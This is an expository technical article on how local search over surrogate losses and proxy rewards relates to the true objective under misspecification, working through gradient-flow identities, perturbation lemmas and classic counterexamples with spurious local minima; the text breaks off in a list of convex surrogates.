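# Local minima of surrogate losses and the true objective under misspecification

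## Surrogate losses, true objectives and local search

Training a machine-learning system means searching for values of its adjustable numbers, called parameters, that make it good at some task. The designers care about the true objective, such as the share of X-rays a classifier gets wrong or the actual quality of an assistant's answers. Training usually works to reduce a surrogate loss, which stands in for the true objective because a computer can evaluate it quickly and reduce it in small steps. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from scores on its own behaviour, conventionally maximises a reward instead of minimising a loss, and the stand-in is called a proxy reward. Changing the sign of a reward turns it into a loss, so a local maximum of a proxy reward is a local minimum of the corresponding loss.

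Local search on a surrogate loss stops where the surrogate is flat, which may not be at its global minimum. Whether the stopping point is good under the true objective depends on how the two functions are related. A bad result can have several causes, which call for different remedies.

### Why training uses a surrogate

Consider a classifier that computes a weighted sum of its inputs and answers "yes" when the sum is positive. The natural measure of its quality is the number of examples it gets wrong. Now change one weight very slightly. Unless some example sits exactly on the boundary between yes and no, every answer stays the same and so does the count. Plotted against the weights, the error rate is a staircase of level treads and vertical risers. As Grosse, in *Training a Classifier*, explains, its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so a method that follows the gradient goes nowhere.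 (Grosse adds that reinforcement learning offers a way to minimise the error rate directly, though a far less efficient one.)

The usual remedy is to replace the step-shaped loss with a smooth surrogate, though some surrogates give a more useful slope than others. Grosse compares two on an example whose right answer is "yes" but that the classifier scores at −5, equivalent to a probability of 0.0067 for "yes". Squared error has a slope of only about −0.0066 there, so this serious mistake has almost no influence on training. Cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, has a slope of about −0.993, roughly 150 times steeper.

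When the true objective is what people would prefer, the obstacle is the expense of collecting their judgements, since training may need millions of them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes direct human feedback as prohibitively expensive for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. The paper instead uses a reward model, a second network that predicts which of two short video clips a person would prefer. The policy, which chooses the actions, trained against those predictions, and people gave feedback on less than 1% of its interactions.

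Human labels remain expensive. Lambert (2025, revised 2026) estimates in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a human preference label costs a dollar or more, while one from a leading AI model costs less than a cent. Long tasks are more expensive to label. For *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used roughly 800 hours of human work to label 1,019 recordings of AI agents operating computers, with three annotators on each. At that rate, about 47 minutes per recording, a million recordings would take about 785,000 hours. The few AI judges accurate enough to trust were too expensive to run at that scale.

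Automatic checks are often surrogates too. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) points out that rewards for mathematics usually don't depend on the intermediate steps of an argument, and that rewards for code are based on unit tests, which can never cover everything a program should do.

### Gradient descent and where it halts

Write S(x) for the surrogate loss at parameters x. Its gradient, ∇S(x), is the list of slopes in each direction, and it points the way in which S rises fastest. Gradient descent starts somewhere and repeatedly moves a short distance the opposite way:

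x(next) = x − η∇S(x),

where η is the step size. If the gradient never changes faster than some rate β, then any step size below 2/β lowers S at every step until the gradient reaches zero, a result that Sutherland (2024), in *Optimization*, derives as the descent lemma. Letting the steps shrink towards nothing turns the sequence of jumps into a smooth path, called gradient flow, which obeys dx/dt = −∇S(x). Theorists like the flow because it is easier to analyse, and it is a fair approximation where training uses small steps, as the later training of language models often does.

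A stationary point is any x where the gradient of S is zero. It may be a local minimum, where S is no higher than at any nearby point, a maximum, or a saddle, from which S rises in some directions and falls in others. The global minimum is the lowest of the local minima. The function x·cos(πx), which Dive into Deep Learning's *Optimization and Deep Learning* plots between −1 and 2, has a shallow local minimum near −0.3 and its global minimum near 1.1. The basin of a minimum is the set of starting points from which gradient descent ends there.

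A plateau is a region where the gradient is close to zero but there is no minimum. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of minimising tanh(x), an S-shaped curve, from x = 4, where the slope is only 0.0013. The search moves in the right direction, but so slowly that an observer could easily think it had finished. Here, "stall" means any long halt, at a local minimum or on a plateau.

The general guarantee for gradient descent is weaker than one might hope. Kakade's *Stationary points, non-convex optimization, and more* states that after k updates with a suitable step size, the search has visited at least one point where the squared length of the gradient is of order 1/k. It is computationally hard to determine whether that point lies near a saddle, a local minimum or the global minimum. Convex functions, which are bowl-shaped, are the exception, because all their stationary points are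 global minima. But a convex loss does not stay convex in the parameters of a neural network. Sutherland's smallest example is a network with one weight w and the output max(0, wx), trained with squared error to return 1 for the input 1. For every negative w the output is 0 and the loss is exactly 1, so a search that starts there never moves. Each of those points is technically a local minimum, because no nearby point has a lower loss, even though w = 1 would bring the loss to zero.

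### Two senses of misspecification

So far, the same parameters could be best under both the surrogate and the true objective. Misspecification is the case where this is impossible, and the term covers two quite different situations.

In a restricted class, the allowed models cannot express the best answer. For example, no straight line can separate two groups whose real boundary is a circle, whatever loss is used to fit it. *Constrained Classification and Policy Learning* (2021) considers this situation likely whenever the constraint has an origin unrelated to the data. Many common surrogates are calibrated, meaning that with no restriction on the model their minimiser also minimises the classification error, but calibration alone does not guarantee that minimising the surrogate finds the best model inside a restricted class. A similar problem arises when predictions feed into a later decision.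 *Decision-Focused Learning with Directional Gradients* (2024) observes that the case for many surrogates in that setting tacitly assumes a model whose predictions nearly match the outcomes. A restricted class generally contains no such model.

With a wrong target, the surrogate measures the wrong thing, as when a reward model scores long answers too highly. A more flexible policy will not fix this error and, if anything, will have more ways to exploit it. Both senses of misspecification can occur in one system. A reward model too simple to represent people's preferences has a restricted class, and its mistakes then give the policy trained on it a wrong target.

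Neither is the same as overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. Lambert distinguishes overfitting from over-optimisation by what the two diverging curves measure. In overfitting, both curves measure the same task on different data. Over-optimisation means optimising a proxy so far that real quality suffers. The policy does get better at the proxy, but the proxy doesn't exactly match the goal.

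### How the true loss moves while training lowers the surrogate

Let R(x) be the true objective, written as a loss so that lower is better, and suppose that gradient flow runs on S alone. By the chain rule, R changes at the rate given by its own gradient multiplied into the velocity of x. The velocity is −∇S, and therefore

dR/dt = −⟨∇R(x), ∇S(x)⟩,

where the angle brackets denote the inner product, the sum of the products of matching slopes. Putting S in place of R gives dS/dt = −‖∇S‖², which is never positive, so the surrogate always improves or stands still. R has no such protection. It falls while the two gradients make an angle of less than 90 degrees, and it rises when the angle is wider. Where ∇S is zero everything stops, whatever the value of R and however steeply R slopes at that point.

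The same reasoning holds approximately for steps of finite size. If the gradient of R changes at a rate of at most β, one step changes R by no more than −η⟨∇R, ∇S⟩ + ½βη²‖∇S‖², so a positive inner product and a small enough step guarantee an improvement. The identity requires R to have a gradient. The error count on a finite set of examples is piecewise constant in the weights, so its gradient is zero or undefined everywhere, but the error rate over a whole population usually varies smoothly with the weights, so the identity applies to it.

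The gradients of a surrogate and the true objective can agree at one point and conflict at another. Du, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity*, give an example with a main loss (θ − 10)² and an auxiliary loss θ². At θ = −20 the slopes are −60 and −40, so a small step that lowers one loss also lowers the other. At θ = 5 they are −10 and +10, so a small step that lowers one raises the other. Du and colleagues proposed using the auxiliary gradient only where it does not oppose the main one, and proved that the search still converges to a local minimum of the main loss if the steps are small enough. However, their rule requires the gradient of the main loss, and a designer who had that gradient for the true objective would have much less need for a surrogate.

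*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) gives a statistical version of the condition for a policy that produces its outputs at random. To first order, a small update towards one score raises a second score if, among the current policy's outputs, those that do well on the first also tend to do well on the second. Because the outputs change as the policy changes, a correlation that was positive early in training can turn negative later.

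The size of the surrogate's error therefore matters less than the error's slope. A surrogate that is wrong by the same large constant everywhere has exactly the gradient of R, so it does no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the corresponding point about choosing the best of several outputs by a proxy, since a constant error leaves the ranking unchanged. Small errors, however, can stop the search far from the minimum. Take R(x) = (x + 1)² and let the surrogate be R(x) + 0.01·sin(300x). The two functions never differ by more than 0.01, but the sine term has slopes of up to 3, enough to cancel the slope of R anywhere within 1.5 of the minimum. Gradient flow from x = 0 stops at the first local minimum it reaches, at x ≈ −0.008, where R is still close to 1.

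### A worked example with two wells

A single parameter is enough to show most of what can happen. Keep the true loss R(x) = (x + 1)², whose best point is x = −1, and let the surrogate be

S(x) = (x² − 1)² + 0.3x.

The first term makes two equal wells, at −1 and 1, and the second makes the left well deeper. The slope of S, 4x³ − 4x + 0.3, is zero at three points. Two are minima, one at x ≈ −1.04, where S is −0.305 and R is about 0.001, and the other at x ≈ 0.96, where S is 0.294 and R is about 3.84. The third is a local maximum between them, near x = 0.075, where S is 1.01. The surrogate is good in the sense that its global minimum almost coincides with the best point of R, but whether a local search finds that minimum depends on which side of the local maximum it starts.

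At a starting point of 0.05, S has slope 0.1005 and R has slope 2.1. Both slopes are positive, so descending S also lowers R, at an initial rate of 0.21. At a starting point of 0.10, S has slope −0.096 and R has slope 2.2, so descending S raises R at almost the same initial rate. Moving the starting point from 0.05 to 0.10 changes the final result from nearly perfect to very bad.

Replacing 0.3x with −0.3x mirrors S, so the deeper well is now on the right. The global minimum of S is near 1.04, where the true loss R is about 4.14. A search that ends in the shallower minimum, near −0.96, has a true loss of about 0.002.

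| Tilt of S | Start | Gradient flow ends near | Kind of minimum of S | R at start | R at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.3x | 0.05 | −1.04 | global | 1.10 | 0.001 |
| +0.3x | 0.10 | 0.96 | lesser | 1.21 | 3.84 |
| +0.3x | 2.00 | 0.96 | lesser | 9.00 | 3.84 |
| −0.3x | −0.10 | −0.96 | lesser | 0.81 | 0.002 |
| −0.3x | −0.05 | 1.04 | global | 0.90 | 4.14 |

In the run from 2.00, the true loss R falls throughout, yet the result is still poor. A steady fall in R during training is therefore no evidence that the search will end at a good solution. The search stays at 0.96 because of S. A move of 0.1 to the left would lower R by 0.38, but it would also raise S by 0.03, and gradient descent on S will not make even that small an increase.

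Basins also depend on the step size. Under gradient flow, x = 2 belongs to the basin of the right-hand well. With a step size of η = 0.1, the slope of 24.3 at that point moves the search over the ridge to −0.43 in one step, and the search then settles near −1.04. It reached the surrogate's global minimum by luck. The curvature of S at x = 2 is 44, so the descent lemma covers only step sizes below about 0.045, and with the opposite tilt a similar jump would have carried the search away from the global minimum.

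### Four outcomes to tell apart

In the example with the tilt of −0.3x, the global minimum of the surrogate S is a poor solution under the true objective R. Restarting from many places, adding noise or using a better optimiser all make the search more likely to find that minimum, so they tend to make R worse. Only changing the surrogate or limiting how far training optimises it will help.

With the tilt of +0.3x and a start at 0.10, a lesser minimum is bad while the global minimum is fine, so restarts and noise are the right remedy. But a designer can't tell from the true loss alone which of the two situations applies. In the table, the true loss rises from 1.21 to 3.84 in one run and from 0.90 to 4.14 in another. The two would look much alike on a chart, though one ended in a lesser minimum and the other in the global minimum. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of how low S can go,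 which nobody usually has for a large network.

A search can also stall on a plateau. Suppose the surrogate is tanh(x), R is still (x + 1)², and the search starts at x = 4, where R is 25. Gradient flow takes about 375 units of time to reach x = 0, including 323 for the first unit of distance. From x = 0 it takes 1.4 more to reach x = −1, where R is zero. Someone who stopped the run at time 300 would report a very poor result and might blame a local minimum, although the surrogate has none. Running the search for longer would work here, as would a surrogate with steeper slopes. Shang and colleagues prove that a related stall can last arbitrarily long when a policy drifts towards outputs of middling reward.

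Finally, stopping early may help, because the search can pass through a better point than the one where it ends. *Critical-State RL* (2026) gives a simple example with a proxy reward of 1 − e^(−θ) and a true reward equal to the proxy minus 0.15θ. The proxy always increases with θ and has no stationary point, so the search cannot get stuck at a local optimum. The true reward peaks at θ ≈ 1.90. In the simulated run, it reached 0.565 at step 10 and fell to 0.449 by step 60, while the proxy rose from 0.847 to 0.969. Over 400 noisy repetitions, a stopping rule based on the true reward stopped after 9.2 steps on average, with a reward of 0.560. A rule based only on the proxy stopped after 19.0 steps, with a true reward of 0.547. Relying on the proxy lost little reward in this example, but that depends on the proxy levelling off soon after the true reward peaks.

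The same rise and fall occurs in larger systems. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a language model trained on checklist scores. As this proxy score kept rising to 72%, a separate "gold" score on medical questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. Local minima are not necessary for this pattern. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues found a fall after an initial gain in 19.3% of their simulated experiments, using an algorithm that computes the best policy for each level of optimisation pressure instead of climbing a gradient.

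That figure also means that most of their experiments showed no such fall, so early stopping is a poor default. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) of methods that select among a model's outputs after training. As selection grows stronger, the true reward may improve steadily, improve and then decline, decline from the start, or decline and later improve. In the last case, a designer who stops at the first sign of harm misses the later gain.

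## Proofs and counterexamples on shared local minima

Gradient descent on a surrogate S works well if the local minimum it reaches is near a good minimum of the true loss R. The two minima rarely coincide exactly, because almost any error in the surrogate prevents the slopes of both functions from being zero at the same point. Theorems therefore give conditions under which every local minimum of S has a minimum of R nearby. Depending on the theorem, these conditions limit the size, slope or curvature of the surrogate's error, E = S − R.

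None of these conditions is necessary. For example, if S is 2R or e^R, then ∇S is a positive multiple of ∇R, and the two functions have the same minima even if their values are far apart.

### Close values and shallow minima

Suppose that |E| never exceeds some small number ν. The global minimum of S is then nearly optimal for R. If x_S minimises S and x_R minimises R,

R(x_S) ≤ S(x_S) + ν ≤ S(x_R) + ν ≤ R(x_R) + 2ν.

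This guarantee does not extend to local minima. The earlier surrogate with a small ripple, (x + 1)² + 0.01·sin(300x), has about 143 local minima between −2.5 and 0.5, while its true loss has one. Similarly, Mei, Bai and Montanari (2016) point out in *The Landscape of Empirical Risk for Non-convex Losses* that a bound on the gap between the loss on a training sample and the loss over the whole population locates the global minimum but does not rule out many other minima far away.

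Minima of this kind are at least shallow. If R decreases along an entire path away from one, S rises at most 2ν above its starting value on that path. A search that averages over small bumps should therefore get past them, and Jin, Liu and colleagues, in *On the Local Minima of the Empirical Risk* (2018), established when it does. Their algorithm uses only values of S. At each step it adds random Gaussian displacements of standard deviation σ to the current point, estimates the slope of the locally averaged surrogate from the resulting changes in S, and moves downhill with a little extra noise to escape saddle points.

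The averaging multiplies the ripple's sin(ωx) by exp(−ω²σ²/2), which is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ when ω = 300 and σ = 0.02. It adds only a constant, 0.0004, to (x + 1)². The averaged function therefore has one local minimum instead of 143, at almost exactly x = −1.

Averaging generally blurs R too, so σ must not be too large. Let d be the number of parameters and ρ a bound on how fast the second derivatives of R change. Jin and colleagues show that the second derivatives of the averaged surrogate differ from those of R by at most the order of ρσ√d + ν/σ². Because the first term grows with σ and the second shrinks, they set σ = √(ε/(ρd)), where ε is the largest remaining slope of R that the user will accept. Both terms then stay within √(ρε), the tolerance on curvature, provided ν is at most of order ε^1.5/(d√ρ). Under that condition, the algorithm reaches an approximate local minimum of R in a number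 of steps that grows only polynomially with d.

The condition is strict. With ρ = 1, ε = 0.01 and a million parameters, it allows an error in S on the order of 10⁻⁹. The best earlier result that Jin and colleagues cite was much stricter, requiring ν to be below the order of ε²/d⁸. Their condition can't be relaxed much further, because they also construct pairs of functions, with an error only a logarithmic factor larger, on which every algorithm that makes polynomially many queries fails. An exponential number of queries removes the factor of d from the condition, but no amount of computation can relax it beyond that.

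This kind of smoothing removes only the minima that the error adds. If R has bad local minima of its own, the search may still end in one.

### Close gradients and curvatures

Limits on the slope of E give better control. If ‖∇E‖ is at most δ everywhere, S can be stationary only where the slope of R is also at most δ. With R(x) = (x + 1)² again and a finer, much lower ripple E(x) = 0.00001·sin(3000x), the slope of E never exceeds 0.03. S has about 14 local minima, but they all lie within 0.015 of the true minimum, and the true loss at each is below 0.0003.

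That example is harmless because R is nearly flat only around its minimum. A true loss can also have a shelf, where the slope and curvature are both zero but the loss keeps falling on the other side, as x³ does at zero. An error with a tiny slope can then determine whether the search stops near the shelf. Adding −0.0003x to x³ creates a local minimum at x = 0.01, while adding +0.0003x removes the stationary point.

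*The Landscape of Empirical Risk for Nonconvex Losses* (Mei, Bai and Montanari, 2018) excludes such shelves by assumption. A function is (ε, η)-strongly Morse on a ball if its gradient is longer than ε on the boundary and, wherever the gradient inside the ball has length at most ε, the curvature along each principal direction is at least η in absolute value. Every stationary point is then a nondegenerate minimum, maximum or saddle. If R has this property, and S differs from R by at most ε/2 in gradient and η/2 in second derivatives, their stationary points correspond one to one, with minima matched to minima and saddles to saddles with the same number of downward directions.

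One way to see why is to add the error gradually, using R + tE as t increases from 0 to 1. Each stationary point moves continuously as t grows. For a new one to appear, or for two to merge and vanish, an eigenvalue of the Hessian would have to reach zero, but at a stationary point every eigenvalue stays at least η/2 away from zero. Stationary points also can't cross the boundary of the ball, because the gradient there is always longer than ε/2. The same argument shows that each point moves by at most 2/η times the largest gradient norm of E, which agrees with the bound that Mei and colleagues prove. A weaker assumption, about only the lowest Hessian eigenvalue at each near-stationary point, gives the correspondence for local minima alone.

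Their R is the expected loss over a population, and their S is the average loss on n samples. Once n exceeds a multiple of p log p, where p is the number of parameters, both gaps are at most of the order of √(p log n/n). For a single sigmoid unit trained with squared error, they conclude that the sample loss has only one local minimum in the ball. Simulations in the 2016 version agree with this. For each setting, they ran gradient descent from ten random starts on each of 100 generated data sets. The share of data sets on which all ten runs ended at the same point rose sharply from 0 to 1 as n passed a threshold roughly proportional to d log d, where d is the number of inputs.

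The correspondence can also preserve several minima. When the task is to locate the centres of two equally common Gaussian clusters, the population loss has two global minima, which differ only in the order of the clusters. With enough data, the sample loss has exactly two local minima in the region the theorem covers.

### From sampling error to systematic error

Both sets of theorems were developed for sampling error, but their core applies to any error that meets the conditions. Jin and colleagues suggest two other uses: losses with noise added to protect private data, and losses containing an inner maximisation that a computer can solve only approximately. The correspondence of stationary points likewise holds for any S and R whose gradients and second derivatives are close enough.

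The reason to expect small gaps does not carry over from sampling error to systematic error. Sampling error shrinks as the sample grows, but a systematic error, such as a reward model's preference for long answers, remains if the people who supply more comparisons share that preference. With R(x) = (x + 1)² and an error of −0.5x, the surrogate has its minimum at −0.75, where the true loss is 0.0625. A larger sample only locates −0.75 more precisely. In practice, training involves two gaps, one between the surrogate on a sample and the surrogate over the population, and another between the population surrogate and the true objective. The sampling rates of Mei and colleagues cover the first.

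The second condition is hard to check. Developers usually test a reward model by comparing its scores or rankings with human judgements on a set of outputs. Even a perfect match on that set would not bound the model's error on all outputs, let alone the gradient of that error with respect to a policy's parameters.

In their classification results, Mei and colleagues also assume that the model is correct, meaning that the probability of a "yes" is exactly a sigmoid of some weighted sum of the inputs. If no weights allowed by the model reproduce the true probabilities, the population loss may have more than one minimum, and the loss on a large sample will share any bad minima.

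### A perturbation lemma

A single local minimum can survive even if two objectives are not close over the whole space. Sontag and Sussmann (1989) prove a lemma in *Backpropagation Can Give Rise to Spurious Local Minima* that requires conditions only inside one ball. Suppose f and g are twice continuously differentiable on a closed ball of radius r, and f is stationary at the centre. Suppose also that, throughout the ball, the curvature of f is at least C in every direction and the gradient of g has norm at most A. If Cr > 2A, then f + g has a local minimum in the interior of the ball.

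The proof takes a few lines. Move from the centre towards the boundary in any straight line. The slope of f starts at zero and grows at a rate of at least C, so after a distance t it is at least Ct. By the time the line reaches the boundary, f has risen by at least Cr²/2. Over the same distance g can fall by at most Ar. The sum f + g is therefore higher at every boundary point than at the centre, by at least

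Cr²/2 − Ar = (r/2)(Cr − 2A) > 0.

A continuous function on a closed ball reaches its lowest value somewhere in the ball. Here the function is lower at the centre than anywhere on the boundary, so its lowest point is in the interior and is a local minimum.

Now let f be the true loss R and g the error E. If the slope of the error is small enough near a well-curved minimum of R, the surrogate also has a local minimum nearby. At this new minimum the gradients of R and E cancel, so the gradient of R, like that of E, has length at most A. Because the slope of R grows at a rate of at least C away from the original minimum, the new one lies within A/C of it, and the true loss is higher there by at most A²/(2C). For R(x) = (x + 1)², with C = 2, an error whose slope never exceeds 0.1 moves the minimum by at most 0.05 and raises the true loss by at most 0.0025.

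The lemma also applies with the roles exchanged, so that f is the error and g is the true loss. If the error has a well-curved dip and the slope of R stays below Cr/2 around it, the surrogate has a local minimum there. For the ripple 0.01·sin(300x), a ball of radius 0.0029 around each trough gives C ≈ 580 and Cr/2 ≈ 0.84, so the lemma guarantees a spurious minimum in every such ball where the slope of R stays below 0.84. Spurious minima can occur at slopes up to almost 3, so this threshold is conservative. On a plateau of R, where A is close to zero, almost any dip in the error becomes a minimum of the surrogate.

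### One sigmoid unit and 125 examples

Sontag and Sussmann needed the lemma for a counterexample to the common belief at the time that a network without hidden layers could have no spurious local minima. Their network is a single unit that computes tanh(w·v), where v is a list of five inputs, each +1 or −1, and w is the list of five weights. The desired output is +1 for all 125 examples, and the surrogate is the sum of squared errors.

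Five of the vectors appear 15 times each, and their opposites appear once each. The remaining 45 examples are copies of the vector whose entries are all −1. An example is classified correctly if w·v is positive. At least one scanned copy of the paper shows the repeated vector of 45 copies as all +1, but the entries must be −1 because equal positive weights would otherwise classify all 45 copies correctly and remove the conflict.

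| Input v | Copies | w·v with all weights at 1.354 | w·v with weights (1, 1, 1, −2, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, −1, −1) | 15 | 1.35 | 7 |
| (1, 1, −1, 1, −1) | 15 | 1.35 | 1 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1, 1) | 15 | 1.35 | 1 |
| (−1, 1, 1, −1, 1) | 15 | 1.35 | 1 |
| (−1, 1, 1, 1, −1) | 15 | 1.35 | 1 |
| Opposites of the five above | 1 each | −1.35 each | −7 once, −1 four times |
| (−1, −1, −1, −1, −1) | 45 | −6.77 | 1 |
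| **Squared error** | | 199 | 22 |
| **Misclassified** | | 50 | 5 |

Without the last 45 examples, the first 80 remain. For each pair of opposites, 15 copies pull the unit's output towards +1 and one copy pulls it towards −1. The squared error for each pair is smallest when the output is 0.875, which requires w·v = ½ ln 15 ≈ 1.354. Setting every weight to 1.354 gives this output for all five pairs at once, so it minimizes the squared error on these 80 examples.

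On the other 45 examples, the output there is −0.999997 where the desired output is +1, so the error is almost as large as it can be. But the tanh curve is almost flat at that point, so a small change in the weights hardly alters this error. In the lemma, f is the squared error on the 80 examples and g is the squared error on the 45. Sontag and Sussmann make their estimates after a change of variables, but the lemma also works directly on the weights. In a ball of radius 0.01, the curvature of f is at least 0.52 and the gradient of g is at most 0.0023. Cr is then 0.0052, which exceeds 2A at 0.0046, so the full surrogate has a local minimum within 0.01 of the point where all the weights equal 1.354.

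Sontag and Sussmann compare only squared errors. They show that the local minimum is not global because its squared error is 199, while a unit with zero weights, whose output is always 0, has a squared error of 125. The true objective is the number of misclassified examples, which is 50 out of 125 at the local minimum. Every choice of weights misclassifies at least five examples, because v and −v cannot both give a positive sum, and the weights (1, 1, 1, −2, −2) misclassify exactly five.

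The surrogate's global minimum also fails on only five examples. If the 45 copies were wrong, they would contribute at least 45 to the squared error. If one of the vectors with 15 copies were wrong, its pair would contribute at least 16 and the other four pairs at least 3.75 each, for a total of at least 31. Both totals are higher than the 22 achieved by the weights (1, 1, 1, −2, −2). The surrogate in this example therefore has a non-global local minimum where the true objective is poor, like the two-well surrogate with a start at 0.10.

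It has limited practical relevance. Gradient flow never increases the surrogate loss, so a run that starts from zero weights, where the squared error is 125, cannot end at a minimum where the squared error is 199. The same holds for any run that starts with small enough weights, as training usually does.

The conflict arises because the class is restricted. A rule that always answered +1 would make no mistakes, but a unit without a threshold cannot express it. The unit's best weights make five mistakes. Squared error would be lowest if the unit output 0.875 on five of the vectors and +1 on the last, but no weights produce all of these outputs together. The probabilities therefore do not follow a sigmoid of any weighted sum, and the data violate the assumption under which Mei and colleagues prove that the minimum is unique.

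### Separable data and a minimum that fails to separate them

A different failure can occur even when some weights classify every example correctly. Such data are called linearly separable, and the perceptron rule, an older method that changes the weights only after a mistake, always succeeds on them. Brady, Raghavan and Slawny (1989), in *Back propagation fails to separate where perceptrons succeed*, construct separable data sets for which the only minimum of the squared error misclassifies some examples, so descent fails from any start. They also give an example with four two-dimensional vectors in which a local minimum has a large basin, so descent is likely to fail.

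The cause of the first failure is easiest to see with a linear unit, whose output is wx + b. Suppose that the input x = 0 appears twice with the answer "no", and that x = 1 and x = 10 appear once each with the answer "yes". Any threshold between 0 and 1 separates the two classes. Training aims for an output of −1 for "no" and +1 for "yes". The squared error is convex, with a single minimum at w ≈ 0.155 and b ≈ −0.428, where the outputs are −0.43 at x = 0, −0.27 at x = 1 and 1.13 at x = 10. The output at x = 1 is negative, so the unit wrongly answers "no" there. With w = 2 and b = −1 it would classify every input correctly, but its output at x = 10 would be 19, which adds 324 to the squared error even though the answer is correct.

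This is a wrong target in the sense used earlier, because the surrogate penalises confident correct answers and its global minimum does badly on the true objective. Restarts and noise therefore cannot help. *Understanding the Loss Surface of Neural Networks for Binary Classification* (2018) describes a linearly separable distribution for which, with some probability over the random training sample, every global minimum of the squared error misclassifies more than an eighth of the training examples. The guaranteed probability is only of order 1/n³ for a sample of 4n, so the result is mainly of theoretical interest.

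Wittner and Denker (1988), in *Strategies for Teaching Layered Networks Classification Tasks*, had already found a second cause, which applies even when the target is too high for the unit to overshoot. In their example, a tanh unit badly misclassifies one of two training vectors and classifies the other correctly. As the weights grow, the misclassified vector's contribution to the gradient shrinks faster than the other's, because its weighted sum lies further out on the flat part of the tanh curve. From some starting weights, gradient descent never finds a separating solution, even though one exists.

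They also state conditions that rule out both failures. If the sign of every "no" example is reversed, an example is correct when s = w·v is positive. Let h(s) be its loss. Then h must never increase with s, it must decrease at some minimum rate wherever s is zero or negative, and it must have a lower bound. To see why these conditions suffice, suppose that weights w* separate the data but descent never finds any such weights. Then at every point in the descent, at least one example is misclassified, and it pushes w in the direction of w* at no less than some fixed rate. The length of the gradient therefore stays above a fixed positive value, so the total loss keeps falling at no less than a constant speed, which contradicts the lower bound. Cross-entropy meets all three conditions.

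### No penalty for overshooting

A smaller change to the squared error removes the spurious minima on separable data. In *Back propagation separates where perceptrons do*, Sontag and Sussmann (1991) set the loss on an example to zero once the output passes its target. In *BP, local minima, perceptrons*, a 1989 newsgroup post about the work, Sontag suggests cutoffs such as 0.75 for a desired output of 1 and 0.25 for 0. With this change, the weights w = 2 and b = −1 in the linear example above have zero loss.

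With separable data and no hidden layer, every local minimum of this surrogate is global. If some example still falls short of its target, moving the weights slightly in the direction of a separating w* moves every example's sum in the correct direction. This lowers the loss on each example that was short and leaves it at zero on the rest, so the gradient was not zero. Sontag and Sussmann also prove that gradient flow reaches a separating solution in finite time from any initial weights, as the perceptron rule does.

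The 1991 remedy removes the bad minimum, but the sigmoid still has flat parts where a search can stall for a very long, though finite, time. For a tanh unit with one weight, an input of 1, a desired output of +1, a cutoff of 0.8 and a starting weight of −10, gradient flow takes about 17 million units of time to bring the weight to zero. With cross-entropy on the same unit, it takes about 5.

The remedy also requires separable data. Sontag and Sussmann show that with a sigmoid unit and nonseparable data, the new loss can still have bad local minima. The 1989 example leads us to expect this, because a strict local minimum with positive curvature survives a small change in the loss, such as a cutoff very close to 1. With a linear unit, the modified loss is convex, so it has no spurious minima whether or not the data are separable.

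### How many minima one neuron can have

In *Exponentially many local minima for single neurons* (1996), Auer, Herbster and Warmuth study a logistic unit with d inputs, trained with squared error. They construct sets of n examples that no weights fit exactly and that produce at least ⌊n/d⌋^d local minima, where the brackets mean rounding down. This lower bound is 25 for ten examples with two inputs and ten billion for a hundred examples with ten inputs.

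Auer and colleagues start with a single weight. One example creates a valley in the loss, and far from the valley the loss levels off because the unit's output stays between 0 and 1. Multiplying the input by a large number moves the valley close to zero and makes it narrow. A new example with a large enough input therefore adds a valley near zero, while its own loss is almost flat around the older valleys, so they remain for much the same reason as in the perturbation lemma. Repeating this gives one local minimum per example. With several inputs, each example uses only one of them. The total loss is then a sum of separate one-weight losses, and every combination of their local minima is a local minimum of the total loss.

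The construction works for any combination of loss and unit that is continuous and bounded, but it requires data that no weights fit exactly. Auer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, every minimum is global if some weights achieve zero loss, because the loss never decreases along a straight line away from a perfect solution. They leave open whether natural data ever produce exponentially many minima. Their examples have desired outputs such as 0.55 rather than class labels, so the number of minima cannot be compared with a number of misclassifications.

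They also describe how to avoid local minima that aren't global when training a single neuron. Every unit with a smooth increasing response has a matching loss that is convex in the weights, so every local minimum is global, even when no weights fit the data. The matching loss is squared error for a linear unit and cross-entropy for a logistic unit.

That guarantee does not hold for networks with a hidden layer. The abstract of *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks* reports that, for almost all practical data sets, networks with one hidden layer of ReLU-like units have infinitely many spurious local minima. In *Local Minima in Training of Neural Networks*, Świrszcz, Czarnecki and Pascanu (2016) give an explicit example in which one can also check the true objective. Their network has two inputs, two hidden sigmoid units and one sigmoid output,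 and they train it with cross-entropy on ten points, five from each class. To find a suitable data set, they studied failed attempts based on guesswork, then used gradient descent on the positions of the points to stop the network from escaping the chosen weights and to make those weights stationary.

At the resulting local minimum, the average cross-entropy is 0.578 and the network classifies four of the ten points correctly. Another setting of the weights gives a cross-entropy of 0.382 and classifies eight correctly. A network that ignored its inputs and always output a probability of one half would have a cross-entropy of 0.693 and, if it chose the same class every time, would classify five correctly. The local minimum therefore has a lower surrogate loss than this constant guess but classifies fewer points correctly.

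## Convex surrogates when no allowed model is right

Squared error on a single sigmoid unit can have many spurious local minima. A convex surrogate has none, provided that the class of allowed functions is convex too, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. Suppose that f and g both belong to such a class and that g has the lower surrogate loss. A fraction t of the way from f to g,

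S((1 − t)f + tg) ≤ (1 − t)S(f) + tS(g) < S(f),

however small t is. Better functions therefore lie arbitrarily close to f, so f cannot be a local minimum. If training reaches a minimum and the result is still poor under the true objective, the fault lies at the surrogate's global minimum.

Linear functions of the input form a convex class, and so do nondecreasing functions, but the functions a fixed-size neural network can compute generally do not form one.

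### Calibrated losses and the assumption behind them

Let the label y be +1 or −1. A classifier gives each input x a score f(x) and answers "positive" when the score is zero or more. The margin, m = y·f(x), is positive when the answer is correct and negative when it is wrong. Three common convex surrogates depend only on the margin:

- hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), which support vector machines minimise;
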